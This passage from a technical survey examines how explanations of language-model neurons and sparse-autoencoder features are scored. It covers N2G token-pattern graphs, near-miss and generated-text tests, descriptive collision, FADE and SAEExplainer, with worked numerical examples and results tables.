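Statistics that penalise false alarms lower an explanation's score even when the false alarms are the scorer's mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adopted correlation for a study with paid online raters, who gave the wrong label about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Even if the unit fired on exactly the 50 images that contain the concept, the correlation would be 0.07, while balanced accuracy would be 0.87.

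A language model that wrongly accepts 1% of the texts on which a unit is silent causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the unit fires on one text in 1,000, even a perfect explanation could reach a correlation of only about 0.30. A low correlation for a unit that rarely fires is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless the scorer's false-alarm rate is known.

The crowd-sourcing study reduces the problem by using the votes, the raters' error rate and how common the concept is to calculate the probability that each label is right. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters both say yes, the probability that it is present is still only 31%. Using an image model's guess about each image as the starting probability reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings. Correlations were still lower than in an automated evaluation, perhaps because of the remaining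 errors, but the ranking of explanation methods stayed much the same.

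## Explanations a program can check: n-gram graphs

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all need a language model to judge which texts an explanation covers, which is slow and introduces mistakes. A program can make this judgement exactly if the explanation is a set of token patterns instead of an English sentence. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced N2G, a method that builds such patterns from the texts that activate a neuron. Gao and colleagues applied an improved version to SAE features to measure precision with less compute.

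### How the algorithm builds a graph

The patterns are n-grams, meaning runs of n tokens, in which some positions can be wildcards. The algorithm makes each pattern from one activating text:

1. It takes the token with the highest activation and drops everything after it, since later tokens cannot affect the activation. It then finds the shortest ending of the text that keeps at least half of the original activation.
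2. It replaces each earlier token in that ending with a meaningless padding token. If the activation holds up, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches any single token.
3. It adds a padding token at the start, which moves every other token along by one. If the activation drops, the pattern also depends on absolute position. This test is one of Gao and colleagues' additions.
4. It stores the pattern in a tree, working backwards from the activating token, so that patterns with the same ending share a branch.

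Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier paper, give a formula for the second step:

importance = 1 − (activation with padding / activation without padding)

They keep a token if its importance is above 0.75, so a token whose removal only halves the activation becomes a wildcard. To widen the patterns, they also use BERT, which can fill in blanked-out words, to suggest substitutes for each important token. The later paper keeps the substitutes that preserve more than half of the activation.

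Take an invented feature that fires on the last word of a cold temperature. In "Overnight it fell to minus 12 degrees", its activation on "degrees" is 8. Treating each word as one token, the algorithm tries longer and longer endings:

| Ending | Activation on "degrees" |
|---|---|
| degrees | 0 |
| 12 degrees | 1 |
| minus 12 degrees | 7 |

It stops at the third ending, because 7 is more than half of 8. Replacing "12" with padding gives 6, an importance of 0.14, so that position becomes a wildcard. Replacing "minus" gives 0.5, an importance of 0.93, so "minus" stays. Adding padding at the start changes nothing. The pattern is therefore "minus", any token, "degrees". If "negative 12 degrees" gives an activation of 5, the substitution step adds a second pattern. Another activating text might add a third, for "Celsius":

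| Activating token | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| degrees | any token | minus |
| degrees | any token | negative |
| Celsius | any token | minus |

To apply the graph, a program checks whether each token in a text is in the first column and then works backwards. Each complete path also stores an activation strength, so the graph can predict both where the feature fires and how strongly.

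This graph makes both kinds of error. It misses "minus twenty five degrees", because a wildcard stands for exactly one token. It also matches "rotate the image by minus 90 degrees", where the feature does not fire. The feature still fired when the algorithm had shortened the text until nothing about the weather was left, but the algorithm did not test the feature on text about geometry.

### Why precision becomes cheap to measure

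Suppose a program searches 10 million tokens of ordinary text, split into 64-token passages, and finds 400 passages that match the graph. The researcher runs the model on those 400 passages, a total of 25,600 tokens, and the feature fires on 300, so precision is 75%. A language model acting as the scorer would have to read all 156,250 passages in the corpus to find the matches.

The search covers ordinary text, so the result needs no correction for the firing rate. A narrower graph also has fewer matches, so it takes less work to check, whereas a narrower English explanation takes more.

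Recall can then be less certain than precision. Gao and colleagues build each graph from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and use another 16 to measure recall. If the graph for the invented feature matches 10 of the 16, recall is 63%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 82%. The interval for the precision of 75%, based on 400 matches, runs from about 71% to 79%. A larger sample of activations would narrow the interval for recall with little extra work.

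### Results for neurons

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a six-layer language model with 18,432 neurons. The model uses the SoLU activation function, which makes each neuron more likely to respond to a single concept. Building a graph for every neuron took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

For each neuron, they split the 20 texts with the highest activations into 10 for building the graph and 10 for testing it. They compared N2G with two lookup tables made from the same 10 texts used to build the graph. One lists every token that activated the neuron, regardless of the preceding tokens. The other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

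| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| First | Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| First | Token plus five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Last | N2G | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Last | Single tokens | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Last | Token plus five before it | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer. It falls between the single-token table, which is too broad, and the five-token table, which is too narrow. Its graphs are still too broad on average, especially in later layers. Foote and colleagues suggest that the graphs over-generalise and miss details of the context.

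These precision figures come from texts that each contain one of the neuron's strongest activations. A matching token may be more likely to activate the neuron in these texts than in ordinary text, which would make precision look too high. On the other hand, the researchers counted a neuron as firing only when its activation exceeded half of its maximum, so matches with weaker activations counted as false positives.

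### Results for SAE features

Gao and colleagues sampled from all of a feature's nonzero activations instead of only the strongest. In one of their two examples from GPT-2 small, the graph has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the feature's activating texts contain words such as "pranks", "Puns" and "Prankster". In the other, the graph has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, and the feature activates in texts full of dates, clock times and serial numbers. The second graph probably fails because strings such as "06h30" and "04Jul65" are too varied for 16 examples to cover, and because short runs of digits also occur in many places where the feature does not activate.

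They also compared their own SAE design, TopK, with the older ReLU design, which penalises activity during training. With the same number of features and a similar number active per token, graphs for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of graphs for ReLU features and more than 0.9 times the precision, so their F1 was higher.

Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. This fits how the graphs work, since a weak activation with no clear pattern lowers recall. Raising the threshold for firing also usually increases recall and slightly reduces precision. The comparison therefore supports the claim that TopK removes activations that token patterns cannot explain, but it does not show that those activations were meaningless.

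Graphs generally worked best for SAEs with many features and few active at once. The main exception was an SAE with 2,048 features, 512 of them active on each token. Its average firing rate is 512/2,048, or 25%, and many of its features fire far more often than that. A single wildcard, which matches every token, has full recall, and its precision equals the firing rate q:

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

At a firing rate of 25%, this empty explanation has an F1 of 0.40. In an SAE with 32,768 features and 32 active per token, the average firing rate is about 0.1%, which gives an F1 of 0.002. A good average score for features that fire often may therefore reflect only their firing rate.

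### Replacing features with their explanations

Precision and recall also don't measure the strength of an activation or its effect on the model. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, explanation reconstruction. They replace each feature's activation with the value its graph predicts, rebuild the model's internal vector from those values, and run the rest of the model. They then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

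They first multiply each feature's predictions by a constant, estimated on training text:

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

Here s is the predicted activation, a is the actual one, and E is the average over tokens. This choice of c makes the average squared error as small as possible. To see how it treats precision, suppose that a feature always fires with strength v and that s is 1 on matches and 0 elsewhere. Then c = precision × v, so a pattern that is right one time in ten predicts a tenth of the full strength. Substituting c into the squared error gives:

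E[(a − cs)²] = E[a²] × (1 − precision × recall)

The graph therefore recovers a share of the squared activation equal to precision times recall. If strengths were constant, that share would be 54% for the "pranks" feature and 0.3% for the feature with dates and serial numbers. Without the scaling, a pattern with full recall and 10% precision would produce nine false activations for every true one, and its squared error would be nine times that of always predicting zero.

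The formula also gives more weight to features that fire often or strongly, because E[a²] is larger for them. The final measure, the model's loss, weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions, so a researcher does not have to decide separately how heavily to weigh false positives against missed activations. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, N2G explanations recovered more of the model's performance than explanations based on two-token sequences alone, and they did better for larger and sparser SAEs.

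Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the same idea with English explanations. They replaced one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3 8B read each explanation and predicted the feature's activation on the last token of a passage. For 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

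Llama predicted too many false activations, correctly identifying only about 80% of silent features on average. The other 20% would amount to about 6,500 false activations per token. Since only 32 features are truly active, precision could be no higher than 0.5%. Paulo and Belrose point out that even 99% accuracy on silent features would give about 320 predicted activations, ten times the true number.

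They corrected for this by adjusting each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. This removed many false activations but also some correct ones. When they replaced every feature, the model's loss was about the same as when they set the layer's output to zero. Paulo and Belrose did find that explanations with higher detection scores had fewer false alarms and fewer misses, so the scores were informative, but they were too lenient to show whether an explanation could replace its feature.

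### What token patterns cannot express

A low N2G score can mean that a feature has no clear meaning, or only that its meaning does not fit into a short token pattern. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-2 features that fire on text inside quotation marks and on a token that breaks a repeating sequence. Both are easy to describe in English, but a list of n-grams could cover only particular examples. Foote and colleagues used a program to search for graphs in which the same token appears both as an activating token and in the context, and found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences of almost any tokens. Its graph lists many apparently unrelated tokens, because a pattern made of particular tokens cannot express the rule that any token counts if it is part of a repeat.

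Gao and colleagues found that SAE features in earlier layers of GPT-2 small have better N2G explanations, while SAEs on later layers recover known concepts such as sentiment better. Increasing the number of active features made N2G explanations worse but, up to a point, improved the recovery of known concepts. Choosing an SAE by its N2G score would therefore favour features that respond to particular words.

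Many features in small models do respond to particular words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the SAEs' training text, in which a few short sequences are far more common than the rest. But a minority of features in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features had more interesting meanings.

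The share of features that count as token-based depends heavily on the definition. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts only features dominated by one token and its variants, and finds that 1.48% of GPT-2 small features qualify. N2G does not need a single token to dominate, because a graph can list many. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies a looser measure to top-ranked candidate features in several settings with larger models, including Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Depending on the setting, between 30% and 78% of these features had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. A list of those tokens could achieve reasonable recall, but its precision might be low, because a feature that sometimes fires on a token can be inactive on most occurrences of that token.

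### Richer patterns

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use N2G in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* to find readable patterns in features that each describe part of a whole reasoning step. Other researchers have extended the kinds of pattern an explanation can contain.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the model's weights instead of from activating texts. They trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads and looked for three kinds of rule:

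- A skip-gram rule requires one item anywhere before another, such as "If" before "then". An n-gram needs a fixed distance between them.
- An absence rule stops a feature from firing. "Speaks" after a Canadian city might promote the output "English", for example, unless the city is Montreal.
- A counting rule depends on how often one item appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

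Absence rules could correct the temperature graph by stopping it from matching when words about geometry come earlier. These rules are hard to discover from activating texts because the item that silences the feature seldom appears in those texts. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such rules in over a quarter of first-layer features.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and had lower F1 scores. A program can easily check 100 rules, but a person would struggle to read them as an explanation. The test used equal numbers of texts that strongly activated the feature and random texts that didn't activate it, so its results are likely to overstate precision on ordinary text. Beyond the first layer, the rules refer to other features instead of tokens, and those features need explanations of their own.

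*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns that are closer to ordinary language. They can combine exact strings, all forms of a word, categories such as colours, and a context such as politics. On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as English ones and much shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the English methods. When the explainer was given a new sample of activating texts for the same feature, it produced an identical description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the two English methods.

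A program cannot check categories and contexts, so Boggust and colleagues use GPT-4o mini to judge the matches. A program could still do part of the checking. For example, the invented feature's description might be "minus", a number and "degrees", in the context of weather. A program could find the 400 places where the words match, and the language model would only need to classify those as about weather or not. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of the 100 passages about angles, it would add about one false positive. The same error rate across all 156,250 passages would add more than 1,500.

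## Test texts chosen to expose broad explanations

A program can search for a token pattern, so the pattern's false alarms are easy to find. It usually can't search for matches to an English explanation, and randomly chosen texts that don't activate the unit seldom contain false alarms. To get texts on which a broad explanation should fail, researchers can search a corpus for near misses, which resemble the unit's activating texts but don't activate it. They can also have a language model write new texts that fit the explanation, then check whether the unit fires on them.

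### How near misses change a score

The invented feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". A detection test could use 100 activating passages and 100 silent ones that all contain "stop", such as passages about bus stops. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would match all 200 and score 0.5, the same as guessing, compared with 0.999 when the silent passages were random. The correct explanation would still score 1.0, and the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would still score 0.80, because changing the silent passages does not affect recall.

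The near misses must also be passages that the broad explanation wrongly includes. A passage with "don't quit" resembles the activating passages, but the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", correctly excludes it. If half of the non-activating passages were like this, the explanation would score 0.75, and if all of them were, it would score 1.0.

Explanations still need to be tested on such texts even if a judge has assessed their wording. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* is told not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of a whole sentence, which should remove some broad ones. But it is given only activating examples, and since "the word 'stop'" fits all of them, none can show that this explanation is too broad.

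In 2024, EleutherAI tested explanations on near misses, passages that activate a feature with a direction similar to the explained feature's. The idea came from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several more specific ones. A text that activates one of these is a natural counterexample for the others. EleutherAI put the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for similar features that fire together.

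Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to falsify an explanation using sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They found that such sentences falsify explanations more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings.

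They also changed the explainer so that it writes explanations as separate components and refines them over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the explanations. Separate components can describe each trigger of a polysemantic feature individually. If the explainer revises its work after seeing near misses, the final test needs new ones, because the explainer could learn to exclude only the examples it has seen.

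A near-miss test shows whether an explanation can exclude the chosen kind of text, but not how common that kind is, so it does not estimate precision on ordinary text. In the example above, half of the test passages that contain "stop" activate the feature, so "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 50% on the test and 10% on ordinary text. If the feature fired on nine out of ten ordinary "stop"s, the explanation would be nearly right, with a precision of 90% on ordinary text, but the same mix of test passages would still give it a precision of 50% and a score of 0.5.

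### Texts on which a similar feature fires

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the choice of silent texts affects scores for real features. In its harder test, the silent texts are ones that make another feature with a similar direction fire. The table gives the average AUC for 100 random features from each model's SAE. A Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model applied them.

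| Model | Random silent texts | Similar feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The average score falls from 0.79 on random texts to 0.68 on the harder texts. Guessing gives 0.5, so the explanations lose more than a third of their advantage over guessing. When the two language models swap roles, the average falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The score drops for every model in both arrangements. The order of the models changes too. Gemma 2 9B scores highest on random texts, but on the harder texts it scores about the same as GPT-2, which was second from last on random texts.

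The harder texts also change the results for the study's main proposal, which is to remove a single dominant direction from a model's internal vectors before training the SAE. With Mistral writing the explanations for the 100 most important features in GPT-2, this raised the AUC on random texts from 0.67 to 0.72, but on the harder texts the AUC went from 0.63 to 0.62. With Mistral explaining Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 on random texts but did not improve on the harder ones. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the improvement remained on the harder texts for both models.

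A lower score on these texts does not necessarily mean that the explanation is too broad. The scorer may fail to distinguish two close meanings even when the explanation is exact. The feature may also have gaps. Tian and colleagues describe a known problem called absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. Absorption is most likely on texts where a similar feature fires. The explanation "mathematics" would lose points on such texts because it covers algebra. That imprecision would come from how the SAE divided the subject, not from an error by the explainer.

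### Features that share a label

If several features have the same explanation, it may be too broad for each of them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this overlap descriptive collision. He examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labelled for earlier research on circuits of features. The features have only 235 different labels, and 593 of them (82%) share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" is used for 101 features. These figures are slightly uncertain because the counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate that McCann mentions does not explain the difference.

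McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to tell which one it is. Averaged over all the features, the remaining ambiguity is:

remaining bits = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

The sum over the labels is 2.85 bits, so a label supplies 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. "Plural nouns" contributes 0.93 bits, about a third of the total.

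Whether this is an error depends on what the label is for. McCann argues that existing scores can't show that an explanation identifies its feature, because two features that fire on the same texts and have the same explanation will get the same score. This is true, but the shared explanation may still be perfectly accurate. If both features fire on all plural nouns and nothing else, "plural nouns" has perfect precision and recall for each, and no description of their inputs could distinguish them.

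Features in different layers could often share a label because a model passes information from layer to layer. An SAE trained on layer 8 and another trained on layer 9 may each find a feature for plural nouns. The 101 features with this label come from 18 combinations of layer and component. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann points out that these are different parts of the model, so a claim about "the plural nouns feature" is ambiguous. But adding the layer and the feature's number removes the ambiguity without changing the description. He accepts that some repetition between layers may reflect real redundancy in the model, and leaves separating harmless from harmful collisions to future work.

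Shared labels within one layer are more suspicious. Ten features labelled "she" come from a single location, as do nine labelled "he". If k features share a label, their precisions are linked by:

average precision = (average number of the k features that fire on a covered text) / k

Suppose two of the ten features labeled "she" fire on a typical text containing the word. Taken literally, the label then has an average precision of 20% across the ten. It could be precise for all ten only if nearly all of them fired on the same texts. So when features in a layer share a label, the label is either imprecise or a sign that the features are nearly duplicates, and measuring precision on ordinary text would show which.

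Some labels were also never meant to be complete. Annotators added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and objects of prepositions. The annotators knew that such features were narrower than their short labels. Other common labels, such as "promotes singular verbs", describe a feature's effect on the output rather than the texts that activate it.

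McCann didn't test labels written by language models, though he expects them to collide at least as often. *SAEExplainer* provides some evidence on this from 2,000 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measures what share of them have explanations among the most similar 10%. If explanations were unrelated to directions, that share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for the default explanations on Neuronpedia, 6.7% for explanations by Claude, and 3.7% for those by SAEExplainer's own model. In one such pair, the Neuronpedia labels were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Similar wording may account for part of the effect, but these labels also leave out the HTML elements and database commands that SAEExplainer's labels mention.

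### Discrimination scoring

The simpler of McCann's two proposed corrections divides a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. A "plural nouns" explanation that scored 0.95 and was shared by 101 features would then get 0.009, even if it was accurate. Labelling more layers would lower the score further, and adding a meaningless word to each label would restore it. The count also depends on exact wording. "Plural NPs" (noun phrases) labels another 19 features in the same data, but McCann's method treats it as unrelated to "plural nouns".

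His second correction, discrimination scoring, uses near misses. For each feature, a program picks several neighbours, which are the features that most often fire on the same texts. It measures this by dividing the number of texts on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. For each neighbour, it then draws pairs of texts:

- t⁺, on which the feature fires and the neighbour doesn't
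- t⁻, on which the neighbour fires and the feature doesn't

A judge reads the explanation and estimates the probability that the feature fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours. An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, but the formula as written gives no credit for ties, so a judge that gave both texts in every pair the same probability would produce a score of 0.

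The judge reads 64 texts per feature (four pairs for each of eight neighbours), fewer than the 200 in the detection test by Paulo and colleagues. McCann has not yet run the test, so there are no results for real features.

The choice of neighbours could undermine the score. Suppose one feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", and another fires on every other "stop". Labelling both "the word 'stop'" is the error the score should catch. But the two features almost never fire on the same text, so the program would not pick them as neighbours. Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their directions, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, might find such pairs. McCann mentions this option and expects the ranking of explanations to be fairly stable with either method, but he has not checked. The neighbours should also come from the same layer. Otherwise a feature's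 nearest neighbour might be its counterpart in the next layer, and an accurate explanation would lose points for failing to separate them.

Discrimination scoring also misses false alarms on kinds of text that no neighbouring feature specifically fires on. If no feature in the SAE fires specifically on bus stops, no t⁻ text will be about one, so the score won't reflect that the explanation "the word 'stop'" wrongly covers every mention of a bus stop.

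### Texts written from the explanation

Near misses come from existing texts, so a researcher has to find them. Writing new texts to fit the explanation avoids this search and works equally well for a unit that fires on one text in a million. Every new text also tests precision, because it is supposed to fit the explanation.

In 2024, EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that either the writing model was too weak or the explanations left out essential context.

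*CoSy* (2024) applies the method to vision models. An image generator makes pictures from the explanation, such as "polka dots", and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on control images. According to *LINE* (2026), a study of vision neurons, the controls are ordinary pictures from ImageNet or Places365, and one of the scores is the AUC for telling generated pictures from controls.

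This score is low for some broad explanations but high for others. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one breed of dog, its explanation is "dog", and one in ten of the generated dog pictures shows that breed. If the neuron doesn't respond to any other picture, the AUC is only 0.55. But if it responds even slightly to all the other dogs, and not at all to the controls, the AUC is 1.0, although its strong activations are just as specific as before.

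*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses a pass mark for language models. A model writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and one set that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first set. With five texts in each set, as *SAEExplainer* uses, a single activating text can be enough to pass. If each text written from an explanation has a probability p of activating the feature, and the neutral texts never do, the chance of passing is:

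1 − (1 − p)⁵

An explanation that is correct on one text in five passes 67% of the time, and one that is correct on half passes 97% of the time. The share of explanations that pass can therefore be much higher than their average precision.

### Separating the two errors with FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure precision and recall with separate tests. Their clarity score compares texts written from the description with random natural texts. They don't have a model write the unrelated texts, because an instruction to avoid a subject can influence what it writes. The formula is:

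clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

The absolute value gives credit to neurons that respond to a concept with negative activations. If an SAE feature activates on none of the random texts and on a share p of the written texts, and ties count as half, the AUC is (1 + p)/2 and clarity equals p. In this case, clarity is the precision of the description among the written texts.

Their purity score uses natural texts, which a language model rates for how clearly they express the concept. The score is high when the strongest activations fall on texts that express the concept, so it corresponds to recall. A third score, responsiveness, uses the same ratings to measure whether texts with the concept activate the unit more than texts without it.

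One example is a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because the activating texts contain the word "belt", but clarity is low because a model given that word writes about ordinary belts. The natural texts did not reveal the error, presumably because few of those sampled mentioned a belt that someone was wearing.

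Puri and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of descriptions | Number of features | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Clarity falls by 0.11 and 0.14, while purity falls by only 0.03 and 0.04. This fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that broad explanations become a bigger problem as SAEs grow. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely and that the explainer struggles to express the finer distinctions. Giving the explainer 50 activating examples instead of 5 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60, as one would expect if activating examples alone seldom show where a concept ends.

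Their comparison of SAE features with neurons is harder to interpret. Using their own descriptions, they measured a clarity of 0.67 for Gemma's neurons and 0.57 for the smaller SAE's features, and they conclude that SAE features are harder to describe precisely. But a neuron's activation varies on every text, so a slight but consistent rise on the written texts is enough for a high score, while a feature that is inactive on most texts gains nothing until it activates. Part of the difference may therefore come from the clarity formula.

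The same study found that high simulation scores do not reliably indicate precision. Among the Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues described, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse.

### Training an explainer to activate its features

*SAEExplainer* uses generated texts to train the explainer as well as to test it. The explainer is a language model that receives a feature's direction inserted into its own internal vectors, instead of reading activating texts. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six explanations for each feature, and a second model writes four texts from each explanation. An explanation's reward is the highest activation among its four texts. Training makes the explanation with the highest reward more likely and a plausible but lower-scoring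 one less likely, and the researchers repeat the process once.

The final test uses a different prompt for writing texts and features that were not in the training data. For each explanation, a model writes ten texts, and a text counts as a success if the feature's activation exceeds half its highest recorded value. The table gives the success rate for 300 features per layer.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
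|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer has the highest rate in every row. On layer 15 of Llama, it beats the default explanations by 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 29. The study reports its lead over GPT-5 on that layer as 3.9 points in the main results but 5.9 in the significance test.

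The success rates are low partly because the threshold is high. A text that activates the feature at 40% of its maximum counts as a failure, so these figures understate precision if any activation above zero is counted as a success. The same explanations do better under the pass mark based on average activations. On layer 15 of Llama, 49% of the default explanations pass it, while 34% of the texts written from them succeed.

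The reward is also a weak measure of precision, because it depends only on the best of four texts. If half of the texts that fit an explanation activate the feature strongly, at least one of the four will do so 94% of the time. Such an explanation usually gets about the same reward as one whose texts all activate the feature strongly. The improvement in the ten-text test shows that training makes explanations more precise on generated text, but averaging the four activations would reward precision more directly.

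### Texts written from activating examples

Tian and colleagues also generate texts, but from a feature's activating examples rather than its explanation, so a bad explanation can't lower their sensitivity score. The two tests are most useful together. If a feature fires on 90% of the texts written from its examples but only 40% of those written from its explanation, the explanation is probably too broad. If it fires on 40% of both, the feature itself probably responds to only some instances of its concept.

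While designing their method, Tian and colleagues found that the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt included an automated description as well as examples. After reading samples, they attributed this to the descriptions being too general and imprecise.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs grow. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. Some of the decline in precision in larger SAEs may therefore come from the features rather than their descriptions. But for an SAE with 65,000 features on the same model, Puri and colleagues measured a clarity of 0.46 with their own descriptions and 0.29 with Neuronpedia's. The large gap between these figures and 0.92 suggests the descriptions cause most of the failures.

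The gap probably overstates their share, because the two studies used different layers and Tian and colleagues excluded many difficult features (51% in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million). A model that sees 15 examples can also copy details that no short explanation would mention. Few of the new texts repeated long passages, but some shared shorter sequences with the examples. In about 21% of pairs of a new text and an example, both texts had the same two or more tokens in a row leading up to the activating token, compared with 18% of pairs of examples.

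### Why generated texts favour narrow explanations

A test that uses only texts written from the explanation cannot detect what the explanation leaves out. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" misses 40% of the activating texts, but every text written from it activates the feature. The table compares this test with two versions of detection, again assuming a perfect scorer.

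| Explanation | Detection, random silent passages | Detection, near misses with "stop" | Generated texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 0.999 | 0.50 | 10%, if they imitate ordinary text |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| one activating sentence, quoted | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | 100% |
| verbs | 0.52 | 0.50 | almost none |

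The 10% for "the word 'stop'" is uncertain because language models tend to write typical texts. If four of the ten sentences contained "don't stop", the explanation would appear to have a precision of 40%, and if all ten were about bus stops, it would appear to have a precision of 0%. Generated texts therefore estimate precision only for the kind of text the writing model tends to produce. Ten texts also give only a rough estimate for a single explanation. Even if the texts were independent, five successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

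A detailed explanation also helps the writing model pack several triggers into one text. SAEExplainer's explanation of a feature for the programming language Dart lists a core library, a particular file, a class and two programming concepts. The sentence written from it includes all of them and produces an activation of 136, compared with a recorded maximum of 81. For the feature that fires on "Hates" in film titles, the written text contains three invented titles with that word, and its activation is more than four times the recorded maximum. These results show that the explanations contain real triggers, but not how the features respond to ordinary Dart code or a single film title, or whether every detail in the explanations is necessary.

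Training on such texts encourages more specific explanations. One SAEExplainer explanation began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it succeeded. After two rounds of training, it described the building, commissioning, cancellation and fate of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, and every text succeeded. The first version was clearly too broad. The last may be accurate, or it may leave out other navies' ships that also activate the feature. The success rate would be 100% in either case.

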